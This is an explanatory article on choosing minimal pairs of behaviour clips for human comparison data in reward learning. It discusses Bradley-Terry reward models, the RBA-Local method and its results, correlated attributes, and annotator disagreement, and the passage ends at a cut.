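# Judging what counts as a minimal change when collecting human comparisons of behaviour

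## What it means to compare behaviours that differ in one respect

Developers often teach an AI system how to behave by showing people two examples of its behaviour and asking which is better. Some of these methods need minimal pairs, which are two behaviours that differ by a small but noticeable change in one attribute and in nothing else that matters. An attribute is any nameable property of behaviour that varies in degree, such as the length of a robot's stride or the formality of a chatbot's reply. Whoever builds or picks these pairs has to decide whether the change is small enough and whether the behaviours differ in any other way that matters.

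*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) describes a household robot whose owner wants it to walk more softly while people sleep at night. In a minimal pair for "softer", the first recording, the anchor, would show the robot's usual walk. The second would show the same robot crossing the same floor at the same pace, with the same stride and posture, but putting its feet down a little more gently. A person who watched and listened to both would pick the second as softer and would struggle to name any other difference.

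*Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (Watanabe, Miki and colleagues, 2025) reports that loud footsteps are among the main complaints about aibo, Sony's robot dog. The team used the speed of the foot at contact as a proxy for footstep noise, and trained a walking controller that reduced this speed to 0.123 metres per second in simulation, compared with 0.417 for an ordinary learned controller. One clip from each controller would make a poor minimal pair, because the 70 per cent cut in contact speed is large and the body also pitches and rolls less abruptly. The quiet controller was also the worst of those tested at climbing slopes, which clips filmed on a flat floor would not show.

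### From a choice to a reward model

A behaviour clip, or "trajectory", is a recorded sequence of an agent's states, with or without its actions. For a language model, the equivalent is a response. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed how to train simulated robots and Atari players from human choices between such clips. Paid contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, they chose a clip, marked the two as equally good, or said they could not compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to answer.

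The software uses these answers to fit a reward model, a learned function that assigns a number to each moment of a clip. The sum of these numbers is the clip's score, r. The agent then practises behaviour that raises its score. This new behaviour provides new clips to compare, and the process repeats.

The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

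P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two clips have equal scores, the formula gives a person a 50 per cent chance of picking either one. The chance of picking the higher-scoring clip rises to 73 per cent if it leads by 1 point and 95 per cent if it leads by 3 points. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

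Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer the unknown scores from the known choices. The training procedure adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes as maximum likelihood. Each label raises the chosen clip's score and lowers the other clip's score. The adjustment is small where the current scores already predicted the choice and large where they did not. For example, a choice the model had given a 5 per cent chance changes the score gap nineteen times as much as one it had given a 95 per cent chance.

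Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so the model learns only from how the clips in a pair differ. The formula allows for label noise (error or inconsistency in the human judgements), but it implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in scores widens. Christiano and colleagues did not think this was true of real people, so they added a constant 10 per cent chance that the annotator answers at random. When clips are close in score, as the two in a minimal pair often will be, the formula predicts that annotators will choose each about half the time. Researchers disagree about whether close pairs train better models.

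### What one answer can carry

A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information, and less if one answer was more likely than the other beforehand. Allowing "equally good" as a third answer raises the maximum to only about 1.6 bits.

Suppose the robot's owner prefers clip B, in which the robot walks more slowly, lands more softly and stoops less than in clip A. Suppose also that the owner's liking for a clip is a weighted sum of its attributes, a common simplification. Then

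r_B − r_A = w_speed·Δspeed + w_softness·Δsoftness + w_posture·Δposture

where each Δ is the difference between the clips in one attribute and each w is how much the owner cares about it. The label reveals, give or take some noise, that this sum is positive. Endless combinations of weights fit that, including some in which the owner dislikes soft steps and puts up with them for the sake of the posture. Now take a pair with the same speed and the same posture. Two of the terms vanish, and the same single bit shows whether the owner wants softer steps or not. The minimal pair has not extracted any more information from the owner; it has spent all of it on one question.

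Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, measured how a single uncontrolled difference can mislead a reward model. In their simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in every training pair the larger cube was red. The clips were otherwise closely matched. A standard reward model chose the right clip in 98 per cent of new pairs of the same kind, but in only 54 per cent when the colours were swapped. A version that learned from camera images fell from 83 per cent to 17, well below chance, as one would expect if it had learned "red" instead of "large".

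No single pair has to show which attribute decided the choice if speed, softness and posture vary independently across thousands of pairs. Fitting a reward model to all the pairs can then separate the attributes' effects, and ordinary preference learning relies on this. But when attributes are correlated in the available behaviour, more labels of the same kind don't help. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 pairs, with labels computed from a known true reward. For a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon, the model predicted 97.6 per cent of unseen choices correctly. Yet the robot trained on it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, against 99 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. Nearly all the recorded spoons had approached from the front of the face, so the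 model had learned to reward movement towards the back of the head, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and kept going. A pair of clips, one with the spoon in front of the mouth and the other with it equally far behind, would have provided evidence against that shortcut.

Some recent robots look for such pairs themselves. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm first works out which attributes a person's demonstrations taught badly, such as how far to keep a coffee mug from people. It then favours questions about pairs of clips that differ in one of these attributes, and it can tell the person which attribute to attend to. In a study with 12 participants, naming the attribute improved the learned reward and made the questions easier to answer. If a person attends only to the named attribute, a pair whose clips are the same in that attribute yields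 no information.

A general drawback of minimal pairs is that questions about one attribute teach the robot nothing about how to weigh it against the others. A pair that differs only in softness can show that the owner wants softer steps, but not how much speed the owner would give up for them. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, when only one attribute had been badly taught, performance with these focused questions peaked early and then declined. One of the human participants was also unsure how far to prioritise the named attribute over the others.

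### "Better" and "more"

So far the person has been making preference comparisons, judging which of two behaviours is better. In an attribute comparison, they judge which behaviour shows more of a named attribute, whether or not it is the better one. The two judgements can easily differ. An owner may prefer a brisk, noisy walk by day and still agree about which of two walks is softer.

The practice of comparing behaviours by attribute came from work on images. *Thinking Outside the Pool* (2019) describes a method in which people mark which of two images has more of an attribute such as "smiling", and software fits a ranking function that reproduces those orderings. Guan and colleagues applied this method to behaviour clips. They kept the Bradley–Terry formula, replaced "preferred" with "stronger in this attribute", and gave the model the attribute's name as an extra input. This approach is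 appealing because the same model of softness can serve an owner who wants more of it and an owner who wants less.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, take an approach somewhere between the two. Their annotators name the respects in which two clips differ, such as speed or safety, and give a separate preference for each. In a task where the robot moves toast onto a plate, grabbing the toast with the gripper is unhygienic but a robot using the spatula may drop it, so "which is better overall?" has no good answer. Annotators made 1,477 separate judgements on 295 pairs of clips for that task, about five per pair. Across four real-robot tasks, the resulting controllers beat the next best method by 38 percentage points on average.

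None of those clips had to be minimal pairs, but minimal pairs are still useful when annotators can name the attribute. Naming it makes clear what the person was judging, but it can still be unclear what in the clip the word refers to. If every softer walk in the training data is also slower, the model could learn slowness instead of softness, even if every answer to "which is softer?" is correct.

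In this example, softness and speed are hard to separate even by definition. Guan and colleagues computed the softness of their simulated walker's steps from how fast its feet landed and moved, rather than asking annotators to rate it. By that measure, slowing down is part of walking softly. For an owner who wants quiet steps at the usual pace, slowing down would be an off-target change, meaning a change in an attribute that was supposed to stay fixed.

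The same difficulty occurs in text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes using a language model to write pairs of answers that differ "primarily" in one attribute, and warns that irrelevant features can change with it.

### Who decides, and what they have to decide

Three roles recur in this work, though one person may fill more than one. The agent builder is the developer who supplies the training pairs before any end user uses the agent; Guan and colleagues give the engineers of autonomous vehicles as an example. Annotators are the people a builder pays or asks to label, compare or edit behaviours. The end user is the person who uses the trained agent, and in Guan and colleagues' scheme watches what it does and asks for more or less of an attribute. End users supply training labels only in unusual cases, when the agent has to learn a new concept.

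This division of labour means that a builder decides how much "a bit softer" is for people the builder will never meet. The builder can read each foot's landing speed from the simulator, whereas the annotator sees a short video and the owner hears the robot from the next room.

Whoever does the judging, a minimal pair has to pass three tests. Write s for the strength of the chosen attribute, A for the anchor and B for the changed clip. For a change towards more of the attribute, the first two tests are

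d_min ≤ s(B) − s(A) ≤ d_max

so the change is large enough to notice and not excessive. The third is that every other attribute that matters stays where it was, or very nearly. Guan and colleagues' training method for such pairs, RBA-Local, is meant to score a properly changed clip above clips that fail any of these tests.

The builder has to set both limits, and they are less settled than the notation makes them look. The lower limit is what psychologists call the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that observers detect at a set rate, conventionally half the time. It depends on the observer and the conditions of observation. Watanabe and colleagues recorded aibo's footsteps with a microphone about 10 centimetres from its feet, and point out that a person standing further away would hear much less. The upper limit is closer to a convention, and Guan and colleagues concede that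 the judgement of how much variation counts as minimal "can be fairly subjective". The test also requires a list of the other attributes that matter, and a builder who had not thought of slopes would have let aibo's quiet walk pass.

The tests also conflict with one another. Making a change bigger is the easiest way to make it noticeable, but this brings it closer to the upper limit and makes it more likely that something else will change too. Aibo gets louder as it walks faster, because it has less time to slow each foot before it lands, so a builder who wants a plainly audible difference will be tempted to let it walk more slowly. For some attributes, and some robots, there may be no clip that passes all three tests.

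## Training a reward model on minimal pairs: the RBA-Local method

Guan and colleagues designed RBA-Local (RBA stands for "relative behavioural attributes") so that people could adjust an agent's behaviour through a series of small requests. For example, when its owner asks for softer steps, a walking robot tries again, and the owner either accepts the new walk or asks for another change. The builder trains the robot's reward model on minimal pairs so that it gives its highest scores to walks a little softer than the one the owner has just seen.

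RBA-Local handles one attribute at a time, so a single model could in principle cover any number of attributes. RBA-Global, the same team's other method, scores each clip on every known attribute, and its reward model needs a target value for each one. The builder therefore has to fix the list of attributes in advance.

### From a pair to a score

Each training example consists of a minimal pair (an anchor clip and a target clip), an attribute, and a direction (more or less of that attribute). Guan and colleagues call the change from anchor to target "minimally viable".

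A sequence encoder, a neural network that processes a clip's states in order, compresses the anchor clip into a short list of numbers. A second network takes this summary, joined to the attribute, the direction and one state from the clip being scored, and outputs a reward for that state. The sum of the rewards over all the states is the clip's score, R. The attribute can be an entry in a fixed list or a phrase such as "softness of movement", which a language model turns into 768 numbers.

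Because the anchor is part of the input, the same clip can score well after one anchor and badly after another. A moderately soft walk is a good response to "softer" if the robot was stomping, but a bad one if it was tiptoeing.

During training, the software compares the target with a third clip, the negative sample, which ought to score lower:

P(target above negative) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R_target − R_negative)))

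This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but both scores now depend on the anchor and the request. The loss for each comparison is −log P. It is 0.69 if the two clips have equal scores, 0.05 if the target scores 3 points higher and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower.

The builder judges only that the target is a suitable small change from the anchor. The training procedure then draws another clip as the negative and treats it as worse than the target, so nobody has to compare the two side by side.

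### Where the negatives come from

Guan and colleagues wanted the negatives to cover the three kinds of failed minimal pair: too much change, too little change, and change in another attribute. In practice, they drew the negatives at random from the dataset.

Drawing negatives at random saves a lot of work because nobody has to find or check them. But the three kinds turn up in whatever proportions the dataset contains. For example, a dataset might be spread evenly over ten levels of softness and ten step sizes. If the anchor is at level 4 for softness and level 5 for step size, a good target is one level softer with the same step size. Out of 100 random negatives, about 90 will have the wrong step size. Of the other 10, about 5 will be too soft, 3 will be harsher than the anchor, 1 will match the anchor and 1 will be a good minimal change.

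Training therefore gives the model many examples of walks with the wrong stride, most of which also have the wrong softness, but very few that teach it to tell a small change from no change. If the clips also varied over ten levels of a third attribute, 99 per cent of negatives would include an off-target change and only 0.1 per cent would match the anchor.

The loss doesn't include the limits on the size of the change, so the model has to learn them from the targets. If every target is one level softer than its anchor, the model will tend to learn that one level is the right amount of change.

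About 1 negative in 100 is itself a good minimal change. If the model correctly gives it the same score as the target, the loss still penalises this, and training pushes the good clip's score down. The size of the push is proportional to 1 − P, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal but only 0.007 for a bad negative that already trails by 5 points. If the other 99 negatives all trail by that much, the single good clip accounts for about 43 per cent of the total push. These mistaken comparisons therefore have more influence on training as the model learns to get the easy ones right.

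Whether they do lasting harm depends on how the builder picks targets. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the score of a clip x is

R(x) = log(p_target(x)/p_negative(x)) + constant

where p_target(x) is how often x appears as the target for this anchor and request, and p_negative(x) is how often it appears as a negative. Random drawing makes p_negative the same for every clip, so the score depends only on how often the builder picks x. If the builder picked all the good clips equally often, they would all end up with the same high score, and the mistaken comparisons would do no harm.

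But if a builder supplies only one target per anchor, every other good clip appears only as a negative. Those clips will score well only if the model generalises from similar pairs. The model can learn the builder's habits along with the attribute. If the builder always chooses changes of one level, a change of one and a half levels may score badly, even though an owner might have been just as happy with it.

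The anchor itself shows no change, so using it as a negative in every comparison would be an easy way to supply more negatives of that kind, with no extra judgement required. Negatives that change too much are harder to supply deliberately, because someone has to decide how much change is too much.

### Results in simulation

Guan and colleagues tested their methods in four simulated domains, with nine attributes in total:

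- Walker is a two-legged household robot that varies in step size and softness.
- Manipulator is an arm that lifts objects, at varying speeds and with varying unsteadiness, in imitation of a child or an elderly person with a heavy load.
- Lane Change is a car that varies in how sharply it steers and how far ahead of the following vehicle it pulls out. Here the model worked from images.
- Snake is a virtual snake that varies in the width of its bends, how much it compresses its body and how fast it moves.

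All the clips were synthetic. Some came from hard-coded motions and others from agents that the team had trained with carefully designed rewards and constraints. The users were also simulated, by a program that generated feedback from measured proxies, such as foot speed for softness.

For each domain, the team chose 20 target behaviours at random, none of which appeared in the dataset. A trial succeeded if the agent came within a set threshold of the target in 500 rounds of feedback or fewer. The threshold divided each attribute's range into roughly five to ten buckets.

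The baseline was ordinary preference learning, which the team strengthened in several ways. Instead of retraining the agent after each answer, they generated a large set of clips with the controllers that had produced the dataset and used the highest-scoring one. They also reported only the baseline's best result across several set-ups.

The table gives Guan and colleagues' figures for the percentage of targets each method reached and, in brackets, the average number of feedback rounds in successful trials. "List" and "phrase" are the two ways of representing the attribute.

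| Method | Lane Change | Manipulator | Snake | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBA-Local, list | 70% (7.07) | 70% (12.23) | 55% (6.45) | 95% (5.47) |
| RBA-Local, phrase | 90% (5.78) | 80% (10.75) | 60% (4.17) | 90% (5.16) |
| RBA-Global, list | 95% (3.95) | 100% (2.80) | 85% (4.17) | 100% (3.75) |
| RBA-Global, phrase | 100% (3.05) | 100% (2.50) | 80% (6.38) | 95% (3.78) |
| Preference learning | 100% (162.3) | 60% (159.5) | 5% (n/a) | 100% (84.6) |

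RBA-Local needed far less feedback than preference learning, but it was not always more reliable. Out of 80 targets, it reached 58 with the list and 64 with phrases, while preference learning reached 53. Nearly all of that advantage came from Snake, where preference learning reached one target. In Lane Change and Walker, preference learning reached every target, but RBA-Local did not. With 20 targets per domain, one target changes a success rate by 5 percentage points, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

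RBA-Global did better than both, reaching 76 targets with the list and 75 with phrases. It usually needed less feedback than RBA-Local because it can halve the remaining range with each answer, while RBA-Local moves in small steps. On a scale with ten levels, halving takes at most four answers and stepping can take nine. The averages leave out failed trials, so a method that fails on the hard targets can appear to need less feedback. In Snake, RBA-Local with phrases and RBA-Global with the list both averaged 4.17 rounds, but RBA-Local reached 12 targets and RBA-Global reached 17.

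These counts also leave out the builder's work. In a separate experiment, Guan and colleagues varied the number of training examples and found that RBA-Local needed around 200 minimal pairs to learn two attributes together. They call this "a reasonable number" and point out that the effort is spread across later users. In Walker, the list version saved about 79 answers per target compared with preference learning. If finding a minimal pair took no more effort than answering a preference question, the savings would exceed the work of collecting 200 pairs by the third target. Finding a pair almost certainly takes more effort, because the builder has to search a dataset for each one.

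The figure of 200 pairs comes from a test in which the model had to tell the target clip from other clips. If those clips were also chosen at random, most would have been easy to reject. In that case, 200 pairs might teach a model to avoid large errors without teaching it precisely how much change is enough.

### When the agent repeats the anchor

Both methods were less reliable near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. RBA-Local sometimes failed by reproducing the anchor. In one Walker trial, the robot was taking very long steps (0.954 on a scale from 0 to 1) when the simulated user asked for more softness, and it went on walking exactly as before. Repeating the request would not help, because the reward model would receive the same anchor, attribute and direction.

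Guan and colleagues suggest that RBA-Local's more complex formulation and architecture may explain why it succeeds less often than RBA-Global. The random negatives are another plausible cause of this particular failure. In the example with ten levels of each attribute, only 1 negative in 100 would train the model to treat an unchanged walk as a bad answer. Retraining with the anchor as a regular negative would test this. The robot may also be unable to take such long steps much more softly, in which case better negatives would make little difference.

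### When the user wants a finer change

In a stricter test, the team narrowed the threshold so that it divided each attribute's range into five to ten times as many buckets. Success rates fell for nearly every method:

| Method | Lane Change | Manipulator | Snake | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBA-Local, list | 25% (5.00) | 45% (19.44) | 30% (8.16) | 40% (9.37) |
| RBA-Local, phrase | 40% (8.63) | 30% (10.5) | 50% (7.2) | 40% (6.25) |
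| RBA-Global, list | 60% (6.75) | 80% (7.00) | 55% (8.00) | 70% (7.29) |
| RBA-Global, phrase | 70% (6.79) | 75% (5.47) | 25% (10.4) | 75% (6.00) |
| Preference learning | 35% (286.2) | 15% (81.3) | 5% (n/a) | 35% (288.0) |

Guan and colleagues had expected this. The test required changes smaller than those they had defined as minimal in RBA-Local's training data, so the model had not been trained on any examples of the adjustment it needed to make.

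Suppose softness runs from 0 to 1 and the model has learned to change it by 0.1 at a time. A user starts at 0.30 and wants 0.54. Two requests bring the robot to 0.50, which passes if the test accepts anything within 0.05 of the target. If the tolerance is 0.01, the user has to ask again, and the robot overshoots to 0.60. Asking for less softness takes it back to 0.50. Real edits vary in size, so some trials will succeed by luck, but a user with a precise wish could alternate between the two requests for a long time.

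In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained a related model on pairs of robot-arm clips, which did not have to be minimal pairs. Each pair came with a phrase describing one difference, such as "move closer to the cube". Simulated users then improved a clip over 15 rounds of comments, but the results stopped short of the best possible behaviour. The researchers attribute this to each revision being made without regard to the earlier ones, so the robot could get stuck in this kind of loop between several good clips. RBA-Local's reward model also receives only the latest clip and the latest request.

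The coarse training data explains at most part of the drop, because a narrower target is harder for any method to reach. RBA-Global, which did not train on minimal pairs, still fell from 76 targets to 53 with the list. But it kept 70 per cent of its successes, while the list version of RBA-Local fell from 58 to 28 and kept 48 per cent. RBA-Local's larger drop is consistent with an extra penalty from the builder's cut-off. Retraining RBA-Local on pairs with smaller changes would be a more direct test.

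If the explanation is right, the builder's idea of a minimal change limits how precisely every later user can control the agent. A builder could choose smaller changes, but users would then have to ask more often. Crossing the whole softness scale takes 10 requests in steps of 0.1 and 50 in steps of 0.02. Smaller changes are also harder for both the user and the builder to see.

### Finding the pairs

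Guan and colleagues acknowledge that training data is harder to collect for RBA-Local than for RBA-Global. Almost any varied set of clips works for RBA-Global, but for RBA-Local the builder "must carefully pick pairs" that show local changes. The builder also has to decide how much change is minimal, which the researchers concede is subjective.

The team did not measure either difficulty and reports no experiment in which people picked the pairs or judged the size of the changes. A program that generates the clips can find suitable pairs by comparing their measured attributes, but a builder working with recordings of real behaviour often has no such measurements and has to judge by eye. In a 2023 summary of the work, Guan and colleagues name reducing the builder's annotation effort as an aim for future research.

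Some evidence suggests that measured proxies are an imperfect substitute for human judgement. In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built on the idea of behavioural attributes but had crowd workers compare attributes in ordinary pairs of clips. They trained one version of their system on these human labels and another on labels from scripts. People then tried to order three clips in which the agent was meant to show a low, medium and high level of an attribute. For a two-legged walker, they got the order right 94 per cent of the time with the version trained on human labels and 70 per cent with the scripted one. For a simulated humanoid, the figure was 66 per cent with both versions. The three levels were far apart (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), so the study doesn't show whether people can agree about small changes.

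The closest thing to a measurement of the builder's task comes from animation. Researchers training a model to edit human movement need a source clip, a target clip and a written instruction, which correspond to RBA-Local's anchor, target and request. Their model produces the edited movement directly, without a reward model. The main problem for *MotionFix* (Athanasiou, Cseke and colleagues, 2024) was finding clips similar enough for a short instruction to describe the difference. Software searched a large collection of motion-capture recordings for each clip's two nearest neighbours and threw out near-duplicates. Annotators could then skip pairs that were not easy to describe, and they judged 7 per cent of pairs too similar and 55 per cent too different.

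So people rejected 62 per cent of the pairs that software had found. At that rate, a builder would have to look at about 525 candidates to keep 200. RBA-Local could well require more, because a minimal pair has to meet a stricter standard. One accepted instruction, "bend down a bit more, stand up faster", changes two attributes at once. Athanasiou and colleagues also tried selecting pairs with a fixed cut-off on the software's similarity score. They found this difficult because the scores were not well calibrated across pairs, which suggests that a builder could not rely on such a score alone.

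*MotionHalluc* (2026), a set of paired motion videos meant to show fine differences, gives an idea of how often similar movements differ in more than one way. Annotators could write up to three corrections for each pair, and 48 per cent of pairs received one, 43 per cent two and 9 per cent three. Nobody had selected the pairs to differ in a single attribute, so these figures indicate what someone building minimal pairs might start with, but do not measure how well careful selection could work.

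Other teams have used software to produce small changes instead of looking for them. *Dynamic Motion Blending for Versatile Motion Editing* (2025) describes a process in which software generated 16 slightly different versions of a movement and people described the differences between pairs of them. The team kept 16,000 examples after removing unnatural movements and unclear descriptions. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MotionMERGE*, combined automatic generation with human checking to make about 837,000 examples of single, localised edits. Such fine edits were hard for existing software. The editing model from *MotionFix* produced a movement whose closest match was the intended target in 35 per cent of cases on its own dataset, but only 9 per cent on the new one.

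None of these projects trained a reward model on minimal pairs, and their selection procedures can hide the disagreements that would matter most to someone building one. For *InterEdit*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected 5,161 pairs of two-person movements with the help of eight annotators. They rejected pairs whose difference was too subtle to describe reliably and discarded examples on which the annotators' descriptions diverged significantly. This makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes the cases that would show how often careful people see different changes in the same two clips.

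## Why changing one attribute usually changes others

More than half of the paired movements in *MotionHalluc* needed two or three corrections. Selecting pairs carefully would remove some of the extra differences, but not all. Some attributes cannot change alone even in principle, and people who look at a carefully made pair may infer a difference that its maker did not put there.

### Attributes that depend on each other by definition

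Walking speed is the length of a step multiplied by the number of steps per second:

speed = step length × step frequency

If one of the three changes, at least one of the others has to change too, so a builder cannot make two clips that differ only in step length.

*A biomechanics dataset of healthy human walking at various speeds* (van der Zee, Mundinger and Kuo, 2022) shows the options. The team recorded ten young adults on a treadmill, setting the speed of the belt and asking them to step in time with a beat. At 1.25 metres per second, one participant naturally took steps of 0.71 metres. Here are that participant's settings for three of the trials, rounded:

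| Trial | Step length | Steps per second | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual walk | 0.71 m | 1.77 | 1.25 m/s |
| Longer steps, same speed | 0.79 m | 1.59 | 1.25 m/s |
| Longer steps, same rhythm | 0.79 m | 1.77 | 1.40 m/s |

Both altered walks are reasonable answers to "take longer steps", so the builder has to choose whether to hold speed or rhythm fixed. Someone walking beside the robot would probably want it to keep the same speed, while someone who only hears it might notice the rhythm more.

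Holding speed fixed while step length changes can also affect how much effort walking takes. *The Landscape of Movement Control in Locomotion* explains that a person can keep up a given speed at many different step frequencies, but one of them takes the least energy. If the participant's usual rhythm was close to that one, the longer, slower steps also took more effort. The treadmill and the beat did not give complete control either. Van der Zee and colleagues report that participants followed directions "reasonably well but imperfectly", and in most trials the researchers left step width to the walker.

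The choice also affects softness, which Guan and colleagues measured by the speed of the feet. Over a full stride, a foot covers the same distance as the body, so its average speed equals the walking speed. Longer steps at the same rhythm therefore make the feet move about 12 per cent faster on average, and the walk scores as less soft unless something else compensates. Longer steps at the same walking speed avoid this increase. Guan and colleagues let other attributes be "minimally changed" but give no figure for how much change is allowed.

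A builder could supply some pairs with the speed fixed and some with the rhythm fixed. Step length would then be the only one of the three attributes that changed in every pair, which would help the reward model learn that the request is about step length. But a user who asked for longer steps could not predict whether the robot would speed up.

The attributes of a text are linked in a similar way. The length of a reply is the number of points in it times the average number of words per point, so a shorter reply must have fewer points or use fewer words per point.

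### Attributes that occur together

Very pointy shoes are often uncomfortable, as Yu and Grauman (2016) observe in *Semantic Jitter*, although nothing in the definition of "pointy" rules out comfort. Pairs of real photographs that differ only in pointiness are therefore hard to find.

The more attributes a builder wants to hold fixed, the harder the search becomes. Suppose there are five, each spread evenly over ten levels and independent of the others. Two clips picked at random will match on all five about once in 100,000 tries, so the builder will have to accept near matches.

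If the attributes are correlated, accepting near matches introduces a bias. Suppose softness and slowness are linearly related in the recordings, with a correlation of 0.8. A walk that is half a standard deviation softer than another will then be 0.4 standard deviations slower on average. A builder who accepts small differences in speed will let in more pairs where the softer walk is slower than pairs where it is faster. Collecting more pairs won't remove this bias, because the softer walk will still be slower on average.

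Writing new examples may not remove such associations, because the writer may have absorbed them. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, asked eight language models to reply to messages in 13 styles, such as friendly, professional or curious. They compared each reply with a neutral one of about the same length. Another language model judged which of the two showed more of each style, including the 12 nobody had requested.

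Asking a model for one style also changed others. On average, its win rates against neutral replies on the other styles were 16.6 percentage points away from the roughly 50 per cent expected if those styles had not changed. When the team asked Llama 3.1 8B to be friendly in everyday conversation, for example, its replies beat the neutral ones on professionalism only 37.6 per cent of the time. A builder could not have predicted most of these shifts from the names of the styles, since similarity in meaning between the names explained only 13 per cent of the variation.

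Cho and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting selected side effects, including extra instructions and further training. These corrections often moved the affected style in the right direction but commonly weakened the style that had been requested. They suspect that the same words and content carry both styles, which would make friendliness and professionalism hard to separate in practice even though their definitions allow it. The replies were entirely new texts, though, so a person making a small edit by hand might do better.

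### What people infer from a change

Even if a builder manages to change only one attribute, viewers may draw conclusions from it about other attributes. Political scientists know this problem from survey experiments, in which researchers describe an imaginary situation, vary one detail at random and compare people's answers. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) give the example of telling some respondents that an unnamed country is "a democracy" and telling others that it is not. The label also makes people more likely to think the country is rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States.

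Two versions of a description are information equivalent if switching between them leaves people's beliefs about the background as they were:

B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every person i

Here Z is the version of the text (1 for "a democracy", 0 for "not a democracy") and B_i stands for person i's beliefs about background features, such as where the country is. If the two sides differ, a change in people's answers may be due to those beliefs rather than to democracy itself. Assigning the versions at random makes the two groups of people alike, but it doesn't solve this problem because the groups still imagine different countries.

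Dafoe and colleagues expect this whenever respondents reason sensibly from what they know. Democracies are more likely than other countries to be in Europe, so it makes sense to guess that an unnamed democracy is there too. They tested this on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support using force against it. Respondents also answered questions about ten background features, including religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, to discourage people from treating these features as results of its present government.

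The researchers call these questions placebo tests, because the two groups should give the same answers on average if the descriptions are information equivalent. With the basic description, the groups differed on all ten features.

The team tried three remedies. The simplest was to tell people that the situation was general and did not concern a specific country in the news, which made little difference. Another was to state some of the background, namely the country's military strength, trade and alliances. This narrowed the gaps on those features and on closely related ones, such as joint military exercises, but seldom closed them. Large gaps remained on religion, region and the other features that the text did not specify.

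The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy. A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version, the president died and the army seized power. In the other, the bullet hit the president's shoulder and the democracy survived. Where a bullet lands is unrelated to a country's religion or oil, and the two groups' answers were much closer on most features. They were closer even on features that the previous remedy had stated outright.

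Each of the more useful remedies has limits. Adding background eventually makes the country unbelievable. It can also strengthen an inference. If the text places the country in the Middle East, "a democracy" becomes a stronger hint about its religion than it would be elsewhere. The shooting story only covers countries where one death could end democracy, and people might sympathise with a president who survives. To check for this, the team wrote a version in which a dictator's death led to democracy, and got a similar result. Using chance doesn't always work either. In another experiment, a lottery decided who received free workplace childcare, and some gaps remained. The researchers suggest that winners may have assumed there were many places and losers that there were few.

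All of these experiments used written scenarios, which leave readers to imagine many of the details. A clip of a robot shows the floor, the pace and the posture, so viewers have less to imagine. But they could still infer from softer steps that the robot is carrying something fragile or that its battery is low. Such guesses should matter less in an attribute comparison than in a preference comparison. Someone who suspects a low battery can still say which walk is softer, but may no longer say that the softer one is better.

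A builder who tells annotators to ignore everything except the attribute being changed is using nearly the same remedy that failed. To do the equivalent of the shooting story, the builder would let software choose at random how softly the robot walks, and tell the annotators that the choice was random.

### Disagreement about which attribute changed

Annotators can also name different attributes for the same edit. Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, collected 4,018 edits people made to Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts. They wanted to label each edit with its purpose: fluency, coherence, clarity, style, a change of meaning, or "other". In test runs, crowdworkers could hardly agree on which edits were for clarity and which for style.

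The definitions of clarity and style probably contributed to this. Clarity meant making the text "more formal, concise, readable and understandable", while style covered the writer's preferences, including tone and voice. An edit that makes a sentence more formal fits both definitions.

Du and colleagues redesigned the question so that annotators chose a single category, "Rephrasing", for both clarity and style edits, and then said whether the edit made the text clearer and easier to understand. The researchers recorded a yes as clarity and a no as style. This produced the best agreement of their five test runs.

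The new question is easier because it sets a priority. An edit that makes a sentence both clearer and chattier is labelled only as clarity, so the change in tone goes unrecorded. That is acceptable for sorting edits by their main purpose, but it would hide the off-target changes that someone building minimal pairs needs to know about.

Agreement was still modest as measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The 11 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test scored 0.36. The score rose to 0.50 after expert linguists relabelled the edits that had no majority. Of the 1,601 edits finally labelled "clarity", 1,023 had at least one dissenting vote. About 30 per cent of the dissenting votes were for style and another 30 per cent for coherence.

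### An audit of hand-made pairs

The people who made those edits were revising documents and had no reason to change one attribute at a time. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), a set of 1,508 sentence pairs for testing whether language models favour stereotypes, required such changes. For each pair, a crowdworker wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group, then changed only the words that identified the group. Five other workers validated each pair.

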